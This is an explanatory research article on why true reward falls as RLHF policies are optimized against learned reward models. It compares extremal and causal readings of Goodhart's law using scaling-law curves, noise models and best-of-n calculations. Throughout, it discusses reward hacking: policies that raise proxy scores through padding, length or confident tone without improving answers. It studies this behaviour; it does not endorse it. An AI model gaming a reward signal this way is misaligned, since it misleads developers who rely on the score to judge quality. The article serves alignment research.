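# Reward-model overoptimization curves: extremal or causal proxy failure?

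## Reward models and the rise and fall of true reward

A language model trained only to predict text does not reliably do what its users ask, so developers train it further. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score responses. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for true reward, which is whatever the designers want more of.

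As training raises the proxy reward, true reward often rises too, levels off, and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. This last stage is called overoptimization. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same task. In overoptimization, the language model gets better at raising the proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy reward no longer tracks the goal.

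### Learning a score from comparisons

Labelers give verdicts, and the reward model has to output numbers. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It ties the chance that a labeler prefers response A to response B to the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. With a difference of 3 it would be 95%, and with equal scores 50%.

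Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the labelers' choices. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B, and a verdict for B would pull the two scores together almost three times as hard as a verdict for A would push them apart. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and researchers have to choose a zero point themselves. The loss depends on the labeler's verdict but not the reason for it, so anything in the text that helps the network predict which response won can affect the score, even if it isn't why the response won.

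*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. To build the reward model, the team took a language model with 6 billion parameters (6B) and replaced the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Reward models trained on some groups of labelers predicted the choices of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time, while the training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. On ordinary responses, then, a reward model predicted a labeler's choices nearly as well as another labeler would have, but optimization changes which responses the reward model has to score.

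### Optimizing a policy and measuring how far it moves

The policy is the language model being optimized. The simplest way to optimize it is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt from the initial policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The model's weights don't change, but the procedure behaves like a new policy that favors high-scoring responses more strongly as n grows.

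Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy repeatedly generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Trainers usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to log[π(y)/π₀(y)], where π(y) is the probability of response y under the current policy and π₀(y) is its probability under the initial one. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. This penalized objective is still the standard one in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

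Averaged over the responses that the current policy writes, that log ratio is the KL divergence:

KL = average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)], with y drawn from π

KL divergence measures, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial one. Two identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. If every response that the optimized policy writes is ten times as likely as it was under the initial policy, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

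For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement at all. Rank the initial policy's responses by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction of them that a given response beats. For that response to win, the other n − 1 draws must all rank below it, so best-of-n makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The log of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among the winners log u averages −1/n, which leaves

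KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, and for n = 1,000 about 5.9. The result depends only on n, not on the reward model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is close to exact when the initial policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice. If only two responses are possible, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is a fair guide for long free-form answers, which seldom repeat.

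### The 2022 measurement

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen true reward rise and fall. They optimized several summarization policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but harder optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Each point on such a curve requires a batch of human judgments, and studying how the curve varies requires many curves.

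Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurement affordable by taking the humans out, and their study is the origin of the curves that later work tries to explain. In their synthetic set-up a fixed judge, the 6B reward model from InstructGPT, defines what counts as good. Its score is the gold reward. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. The initial policy writes pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labels 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as the better one. The researchers hold back 10% for testing.
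2. Proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learn from the remaining 90,000 comparisons. They never see the gold scores themselves.
3. A policy, in most runs one of 1.2 billion parameters, goes through best-of-n or PPO against one of the proxies. In most of the PPO runs there is no KL penalty.
4. The researchers score the resulting responses with both models and plot the two averages against the KL divergence. They shift each scale so that the initial policy sits at zero.

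One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n returned "A sponge" at n = 10, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000 the answer was a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward on a single prompt fluctuates like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

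The gold model is itself a learned reward model, so the experiment captures the gap between proxy and gold but misses any gap between gold and what people want. Gold and proxy models also share the GPT-3 architecture, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models could make the synthetic results a poor guide to real ones. However, they saw visually similar curves in a second environment, WebGPT, which trains models to answer questions using a web browser.

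### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. A theorem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides a second reason to use the square root. If gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL divergence of K can gain more than σ√(2K). In that idealized case, the best possible result is a straight line in d, and a bend below the line means that optimization has produced less true reward than it could have.

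For gold reward R, with R = 0 at the start, the fitted forms are:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fit α and β, both positive numbers, to each set of runs, and both change with the size of the proxy. In the best-of-n form, α is the initial slope, or how much gold reward is gained per unit of distance at first, and β sets how fast that slope decreases. If β were 0, the curve would be a straight line that never turns down.

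The best-of-n peak follows from one line of calculus. The slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/(2β)

Substituting this distance into the formula gives a peak height of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400), and the gold reward there is 1.25. Doubling β would halve both the distance and the height, while doubling α would double the distance and quadruple the height. Gold reward returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice the peak distance. In the example, that would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n in practice shows the top of the curve and the start of the descent.

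In the reinforcement-learning form, the penalty term grows with log d, which bends the curve more gently. The slope is α − β − β log d, and the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is three times β, the peak is at d ≈ 7.4, or about 55 nats. The form cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this but kept the form because replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite without adding a parameter, extrapolated substantially worse.

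The researchers chose these curves by trying out shapes, so it matters whether the curves predict new data. Best-of-n provides a good test because they settled on the form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before running the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The form predicted the new gold scores well. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

KL divergence is not a useful common scale for comparing the two curves. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for a comparable rise in gold reward, and further for a comparable fall too. KL divergence includes policy changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When plotted against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in gold reward.

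### The curve since 2022

Larger models and more data have not removed the problem. Aouad and colleagues rebuilt the synthetic set-up with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gold reward grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Growth as log M fits about as well (for the smallest proxy, √(log M) explains 99.2% of the variation and log M explains 99.0%), but the fits clearly rule out growth as fast as √M. More data therefore raises the peak with steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

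A training run in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same divergence with an off-the-shelf 8B reward model. The policy's reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The divergence also occurs when the reward comes from a general-purpose language model that grades responses against a checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions using such a judge and evaluated it with a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

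A reward model that is accurate on held-out comparisons is not necessarily safe to optimize against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers reward models that write out their judgments as text. Versions that reasoned before answering did better on static tests, but usually lost that advantage once a policy was trained against them.

The true-reward curve turns down only if the proxy's errors are tied to the responses that optimization favors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere, which still ranks every response correctly and so causes no decline. The decline comes either from extremal failure, where the reward model relied on features that do improve answers but optimization pushed them too far, or from causal failure, where it relied on features that accompanied good answers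 without improving them.

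## What the extremal and causal readings claim

The terms "extremal" and "causal" come from a classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. The law is usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and later writers extended his remark to nearly any proxy that fails under pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expanded on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant and separated four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

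In their set-up, a "regulator" wants states with a high value of some goal but can observe only a metric. The regulator picks a threshold and keeps the states whose metric reaches it. For reward models, the states are responses, the goal is true reward and the metric is proxy reward. Raising the threshold is roughly like raising n in best-of-n.

Regressional failure arises when the metric equals the goal plus noise. The top-scoring responses score highly partly by luck, so their true reward is lower than their score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. The failure is also mild, because a higher score still means a higher true reward on average when the noise is well-behaved.

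Adversarial failure requires another agent, with its own goals, to exploit the regulator's choice of metric. Gao and colleagues did not expect it in their experiments because their models were too weak to carry out such a strategy. They warned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models became capable of it.

### Extremal failure

In extremal failure, selection leads to a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to out-of-sample prediction in statistics. Extremal failure is roughly a problem of extrapolation and begins outside the range of the data, whereas the noise behind regressional failure causes errors even when interpolating. Light optimization may therefore not reveal extremal failure.

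They divide extremal failure into two cases. In *model insufficiency*, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the learned version is too simple. A typical cause is fitting a straight line to a curve that looks almost straight in the observed range.

An invented example shows how large the error can get. Suppose true reward depends on length as L − 0.1L², where L is in hundreds of words, and the training responses run from 50 to 200 words. Over that range, the line 0.1 + 0.75L is within 0.06 of true reward, so a reward model that learned it would do very well on held-out comparisons. But true reward peaks at 500 words and falls to zero at 1,000, where the line predicts 7.6.

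The other case is a *change of regime*, in which the relationship itself differs from one region to another. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. For a language model, the relationship might change once responses are so long that users stop reading to the end.

With model insufficiency, a more flexible reward model could in principle learn the bend from data in the training range, although a narrow range makes the bend hard to detect. If the regime changes, even a perfect fit to the training range doesn't help, so the reward model needs examples from beyond the break.

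### Causal failure

Causal failure involves an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions, which differ in where the regulator intervenes.

| Version | Causal structure | What the regulator sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | X affects both the goal and the metric | X | Both may rise, but the remaining differences in the metric say less about the goal |
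| Intermediary | The goal affects X, and X affects the metric | X | The metric can rise while the goal stays where it was |
| Metric manipulation | Any | The metric itself | The metric stops carrying information about the goal |

Their example of a shared cause is a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two correlated tests may both improve, but the training removes one source of their correlation, so each test now predicts the other less well. Their example of metric manipulation is a teacher who changes the grades. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turns metric manipulation into a toy learning problem, in which an agent can alter a variable that would otherwise predict its reward.

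In language models, a confident tone could be an intermediary between knowing the answer and getting a high score. People who know an answer tend to sound confident, so a reward model may learn to give confident answers higher scores. Training a policy to sound confident would then raise its score without teaching it any answers.

A regulator can cause this kind of failure without being wrong about anything beforehand. A developer might have a correct model of wind speeds, use it to choose a site, and build so many windmills there that the wind changes. This is one way Manheim and Garrabrant's concept differs from the everyday warning that correlation isn't causation.

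### Two explanations of long answers

Gao and colleagues applied the taxonomy to their own curves and used answer length to illustrate both failures.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives an example of extremal failure in which longer answers in the training data are better. The reward model learns that longer is always better, which is false beyond some length. The paper notes that this problem had occurred in other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, where optimized policies produced very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

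In the causal example, informativeness tends to make an answer both longer and better, so the reward model learns to use length as a feature. Optimization then yields longer answers that are no better.

In both readings, long answers win more comparisons in the training data, so the Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to score length highly. Making one of those training answers longer, and changing nothing else, would have improved it under the extremal reading but not under the causal one.

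Gao and colleagues describe causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure. Noise is part of the proxy reward, so it correlates with the proxy, but it has no effect on true reward. Length in the causal story also correlates with the proxy without affecting true reward, but it correlates with true reward too, through informativeness. They therefore expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their experiments, and extremal failure to account for most of the fall in gold reward. These were interpretations of the curves, since none of their experiments changed a feature such as length on its own.

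### Selecting a long answer versus lengthening an answer

Calling the second length example causal is problematic because Gao and colleagues describe *selecting* against the proxy, while Manheim and Garrabrant reserve causal failure for interventions. In their taxonomy, if a regulator overlooks a shared cause or an intermediary but merely selects on the metric, the result is extremal failure or a worse case of regressional failure, not causal failure.

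Manheim repeated in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) that a mistaken causal model can lead to either of those failures, but wrote, "This is not causal Goodhart." A commenter asked whether Manheim meant this, and whether causal failure instead meant that the optimizer's own actions push a causal model outside the domain where it is valid. Manheim answered yes to the first question and "partly" to the second.

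A small calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that quality equals informativeness, and that length equals informativeness plus verbosity. Informativeness and verbosity are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance.

- **Selection.** Search through naturally occurring answers for one whose length is 2. On average, half of the extra length comes from informativeness and half from verbosity, so the expected quality is 1.
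- **Intervention.** Take an average answer and pad it until its length is 2. Its informativeness is still 0, and so is its quality.

Selecting for length therefore works to some extent, even though length does not itself improve quality. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a metric that shares a cause with the goal remains a valid proxy as long as nobody interferes with the cause. Causal failure in their strict sense does not occur when one only selects among existing outputs.

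Best-of-n only picks from samples that have already been generated. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski contrasts processes that try many options and output one with processes that get a single path through the world, such as a guided missile. The simplest kind of selection in that essay is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, which fairly describes best-of-n. Read literally, then, the taxonomy implies that no best-of-n curve can show causal failure.

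Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The policy can learn to write padded answers that the initial policy hardly ever wrote, which looks like an intervention on length. However, Demski notes that researchers often use reinforcement learning as an offline procedure, where only the final product counts, as in selection. The mathematics also supports this reading. With a KL penalty, the ideal trained policy is the initial policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A response that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward. A strict reader could therefore argue that causal failure does not occur in most of RLHF.

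Still, the wider usage describes a real problem, a mistake in what the reward model learned. The mistake exists before any optimization and is the same whether the optimizer is best-of-n or PPO. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025) classifies failures in a similar way, by which part of a causal diagram the optimizer has wrong. Causal failure is an error about *structure*, meaning which variables affect which. For example, a drug that clears the amyloid plaques associated with Alzheimer's disease need not help patients if the plaques are only a symptom. Extremal failure is a special case of an error about *function*, meaning the shape of an effect that does exist. An example of an error about function is that biologists expected an animal's metabolic rate to grow as the two-thirds power of its mass, but Max Kleiber found that it grew as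 the three-quarters power.

For length, the structural question is whether length causally affects quality at all, and the functional question is what shape that effect has. The structural question has to come first because the functional question only arises if there is an effect.

In their work on reward models, *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025), Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi also look for the fault in the learned relationship. They conclude that learning from data with a causal structure, while unaware of that structure, leads to misalignment between proxy and goal. A shared cause is one of the three structures they treat formally.

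The strict and wide usages are compatible if we distinguish the reward model's mistake from its effect on the curve. A reward model that scores length for a causally mistaken reason can produce regressional failure under light selection, when the long answers it favors are still partly informative, and failure that looks extremal under heavy selection, if the longest answers are nearly all padding. This makes it much harder to infer the reward model's mistake from the curve.

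The diagnosis also affects the remedy. If length helps up to a point, the designers want a reward model that stops rewarding extra length past that point, but if length never helped, they want one whose scores don't depend on length.

### What moves the score and what moves true reward

Two questions about a feature are easy to confuse:

- Does changing the feature change the reward model's score?
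- Does changing the feature change true reward?

A feature can be a cause of the true reward, the learned reward, or both. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the features of a prompt and response into causal factors, which carry the information needed to predict reward, and spurious factors, such as length or stylistic bias, which have no causal influence on true reward. Its diagram of a standard reward model has an arrow from the spurious factors to the reward, which here means the *learned* reward. In the paper's example of a math problem, changing only the length may substantially alter the predicted reward even though the solution is exactly as good as before.

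If lengthening answers raises the score, the reward model uses length. This result answers only the first question. It can't show whether the reward model is wrong to use length, because a reward model should respond to features that improve answers. Extremal and causal failure both require a yes to the first question, so only the second question can distinguish them.

Some papers assume an answer to the second question. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature, which by definition has no intrinsic tie to acceptability. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a causal diagram of reward hacking in which the response affects surface features such as length, bullet points and confident tone, and these affect the reward model's estimate. The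 diagram has no directed path to the true preference from either the surface features or the response. Taken literally, this means that no response could be better than another and true reward could never rise. The diagram describes how a feature already known to be useless is exploited. Whether length or formatting is always useless, or only becomes so in excess, is an empirical question.

### The working test

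The definitions suggest a test that doesn't depend on how anyone optimizes:

1. Take responses in which the feature lies well inside the range that the reward model saw in training.
2. Change the feature, by an amount that keeps it inside that range, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Measure true reward before and after, and average over many responses.

If increasing the feature within the training range improves true reward, the feature was a valid basis for the reward model's score, and any harm from increasing it further is extremal failure. If true reward stays the same or falls while the reward model's score rises, the failure is causal. The test must stay within the training range. If an experimenter adds 2,000 words to every answer and people dislike the result, that doesn't show which reading is correct, because both predict it.

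A proxy failure can be partly causal and partly extremal. Suppose that in the training data each extra 100 words goes with a full point of true reward, but adding 100 words to a given answer gains only 0.3. The other 0.7 comes from informativeness or some other shared cause. A reward model that assigns the full point to length makes a causal mistake about the 0.7 and can still fail extremally on the 0.3. The split may also vary with the task, since extra length could help an explanation but do nothing for a one-line factual answer.

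Leaving everything else as it was is the hardest part in practice. An experimenter who lengthens a response with new facts also changes its informativeness, and one who lengthens it with repetition is really testing repetition. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay that models the problem with causal graphs, illustrates how the same rise in a metric can help or hurt depending on how it is brought about. Its example is a Soviet nail factory judged on the number of nails it makes, where the value of the output depends on the nails' number, size and strength. Adding machines increases the number and affects nothing else, so the number is a good proxy for decisions about machines. Shrinking the mold also increases the number, but it makes the nails smaller.

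The factory example also shows a kind of decline that doesn't quite fit either length example. More nails of the same size and strength would be worth more, so the number of nails passes the working test. The harm comes from the features that the proxy leaves out, which get worse as the factory raises the number. Gao and colleagues classify such omissions as extremal failure, as cases where the proxy doesn't depend on relevant features. The working test is consistent with this classification to the extent that it rules out causal failure.

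In an example from a reader's comment on the same essay, the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and only points with x² + y² ≤ 2 are possible. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, increasing x to 1 raises the goal from 1 to 2 and brings the point to the boundary. Increasing x further forces y down, and when x reaches its maximum of about 1.41, y is 0 and the goal has dropped to about 1.41. Another commenter observed that changing one variable while holding the others constant only makes sense away from the boundary. A word limit is such a boundary for responses, because an answer at the limit can gain a caveat only by losing something else. The working test therefore needs responses that are not at such a boundary.

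### How far the categories overlap

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the four kinds of failure often occur together, and that a single mistake about causes can lead to different kinds depending on whether the regulator selects or intervenes. The circle example gives good reason to treat extremal failure as a separate kind, even though selecting on any imperfectly correlated proxy already gives disappointing results at the extremes. With well-behaved noise, pushing harder on the proxy still brings gains, though smaller than expected, while at the edge of the circle it reduces the goal. Extremal failure can't be observed without regressional failure, which is always present when the proxy is imperfect.

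The overlap between extremal and causal failure is more troublesome. Gao and colleagues treat failures outside the training distribution as extremal, and an unusual combination of features can put a response outside that distribution. In their causal example, long answers in the training data tend to be informative. A 300-word answer that says almost nothing may have a length and a level of informativeness that are each well within the training range, yet be unlike nearly anything the reward model was trained on. Described that way, the policy has left the training distribution, and the causal failure is an extremal one.

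Defined that broadly, extremal failure would cover almost every error that optimization can find, leaving little to dispute about the curve. The working test avoids this by defining the training range one feature at a time. The 300-word answer is within the training range for length, and the extra words did not improve it, so the failure is causal. Defining the range this way is partly a convention, but it separates two situations that call for different reward models.

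The result also depends on whose judgment counts as true reward. If the gold model in a synthetic experiment gives higher scores to longer answers, adding words raises gold reward, and length passes the test even if users gain nothing from it. The same feature could cause gold reward but only correlate with what users want, so a test result for one judge may not hold for another.

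## What each reading predicts for the curve

True reward can rise and then fall under both the extremal and causal readings, so the curve can distinguish them only if they predict different details, such as where it peaks or how fast it rises at first. A proxy whose only flaw is noise is a useful baseline, because a curve that noise alone can produce is not evidence for either reading.

### Noise alone

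Suppose that proxy reward P is the sum of true reward X and independent noise Z. Gao and colleagues proved that a response with proxy reward p then has an expected true reward of

E[X | P = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The bracket measures how far the response's proxy reward lies above average. The fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true reward. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true reward, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Responses with a proxy reward 3 points above the mean then have a true reward 2.4 points above the mean on average, and the 0.6-point difference is regressional failure.

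The formula is exact if true reward and noise are both normally distributed, and approximately right if true reward is normal and the noise stays close to its mean. Since the fraction is always positive, true reward always rises with proxy reward under this formula. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, so they concluded that either their noise was not normally distributed or another kind of failure was involved. They attributed the gap between the initial slopes of proxy and gold reward to regressional failure.

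Aouad and colleagues compared the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts with a normal distribution and found systematic departures, particularly in the tails. These departures alone can't explain a fall in true reward. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) showed that when the noise is normal and independent of true reward, expected true reward never decreases as the proxy score rises, for any bounded distribution of true reward. The slope at a score s is Var(X | P = s)/Var(Z), which can't be negative because variances can't be. A fall therefore requires noise that isn't normal or that depends on true reward.

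### Heavy tails and dependent errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain how this difference affects what produces a very high score. If true reward and error are both normal, a very high score most likely comes from a moderate amount of each, because an extreme amount of either is so improbable. If only the error is heavy-tailed, the score most likely comes from an enormous error and carries almost no information about true reward.

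*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two contrasting results for policies trained with a KL penalty. Both assume that true reward is light-tailed.

- **Light-tailed error.** If the error is independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty toward zero raises expected true reward without limit.
- **Heavy-tailed error.** Some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the initial policy in KL divergence and gaining no true reward.

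They found the same contrast, under slightly stronger conditions, for a filter that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average true reward grows without limit if the error is light-tailed, and returns to its initial level if the error is heavy-tailed.

Independent heavy-tailed error can therefore produce a peak without any mistake about features. But it can't push true reward below its starting level, because selecting on a proxy with independent errors never does worse on average than a random draw. The peak may also appear only after a lot of optimization. In best-of-n simulations by Gui and colleagues, true reward always started to fall by n = 512 when the errors had very heavy tails. It didn't fall in that range when the tails were only slightly heavy, although the theory implies that it eventually would.

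To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger reward model on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the initial policy. That policy's average score would be less than 0.03 higher.

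The reward models looked light-tailed, and light-tailed error that is independent of true reward prevents overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues inferred that error and true reward must be dependent, and that responses with large positive errors tend to be bad. They acknowledged that a better search might have found heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors where the open ones did not. Light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed error but don't prove it.

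If the inference is right, it still says little about the cause, because "dependent" covers many situations. In some of them there is no peak at all. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let true reward and error be jointly normal with any covariance, provided that true reward has the larger variance. They found that expected true reward still grows in proportion to the proxy threshold, with the slope

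(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / Var(P)

The covariance changes the slope but doesn't bend the line.

A peak can also appear when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the mean get normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get none. Calculating from these distributions gives an average true reward of about 0.9 for responses with a proxy reward of 2, but only about 0.3 for those with a proxy reward of 4, because nearly all of the latter are mediocre responses with large positive errors. (The paper gives the limit of average true reward at very high proxy rewards as 0. It is actually 1, the top of the noisy range, but the drop between 2 and 4 remains.) If the same noise applied to every response, average true reward would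 keep rising with proxy reward.

Gui and colleagues found a more severe version, in which best-of-n can do worse than a random draw if the noise is normally distributed and largest for the worst responses. In one of their simulations where best-of-n failed, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. A reward model could therefore produce a fall in the curve just by being less reliable on bad responses, without misjudging any feature.

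### Why best-of-n depends only on averages

Best-of-n picks the response with the highest proxy reward and ignores everything else about the responses. If the winning response to a prompt has a proxy reward of 2, it is a random draw from the initial policy's responses to that prompt with a proxy reward of 2, so its expected true reward is the average for that group. The conditional mean curve gives this average at every proxy reward. The expected true reward of best-of-n is therefore the average of this curve over the distribution of winning proxy rewards.

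As in the derivation of the KL formula, let u be the fraction of the initial policy's responses that a response beats, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at that rank. Best-of-n makes rank u more likely by the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected true reward is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

This is a standard identity, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reduction to proxy-score ranks. Gui and colleagues proved its consequences for the curve's shape. If Q never decreases, neither does V(n). If Q rises to a single peak and then falls all the way to the top rank, V(n) also has a single peak. In general, V(n) can't have more turning points than Q. A larger n only shifts weight toward higher ranks, so it can do harm only if some higher ranks have lower average true reward.

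The formula also shows how large n must be before a fault becomes visible. At n = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of responses. A fault confined to the top 0.01% has almost no effect until n is in the thousands, so a curve that rises throughout an experiment may still turn down at larger n.

Gui and colleagues checked this on real answers. A 7B language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and reward models scored them with or without the question. With the question, one reward model's curve peaked at n = 64, and the later decline was not statistically significant. Without the question, its curve on the same answers peaked at n = 4, and accuracy then fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The top-ranked 1% of answers were 5.4 points more accurate than average with the question and 3.1 points less accurate without it, a change the theorem requires.

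The conditional mean curve showed where this failure occurred, but not why. Missing information was not enough to cause it, because a version of the test that masked the question but kept its place in the format restored the positive result for the top 1% and left no significant decline. Such failures were also uncommon. In public data covering several subjects and reward models, they occurred only in code generation.

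The same argument applies to the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which also treats all responses with the same score alike. Khalaf and colleagues showed that the two methods give similar policies. They set the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, then kept the highest-scoring response. This procedure comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal policy with the same average score, once the proxy rewards are rescaled to be uniform.

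A causal mistake and an extremal one can therefore produce different best-of-n curves only if they produce different conditional mean curves.

### Two worlds with the same curve

They need not, as an example constructed for illustration shows. Measure the length of an answer, l, in standard deviations from the average, and let length be normally distributed. The reward model has learned to reward length and nothing else, so proxy reward equals l. True reward works differently in two imaginary worlds:

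- **World A, where length accompanies quality.** Informativeness u is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and its correlation with length is 0.6. True reward is u − 0.1l².
- **World B, where length improves quality up to a point.** True reward is 0.6l − 0.1l², plus independent normal noise with variance 0.64.

In World A, answers of length l have an average informativeness of 0.6l, so their average true reward is 0.6l − 0.1l², as in World B. This average is 0.5 at l = 1, peaks at 0.9 at l = 3, and returns to 0 at l = 6. The scatter around the average is also the same in both worlds, since the part of informativeness that length doesn't predict has variance 1 − 0.36, or 0.64. Measurements of proxy reward and true reward on the initial policy's answers therefore can't distinguish the two worlds, however many are taken.

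The best-of-n curves are identical as well:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average length (= proxy reward) | Average true reward in either world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 3.04 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.85 | 0.82 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27 | 0.73 |

The descent is slow because the length of the longest of n answers grows slowly with n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes the standard bound that the largest of n draws from this distribution averages at most √(2 log n). For the longest answer to average a length of 6, n would have to be at least e¹⁸, or about 66 million.

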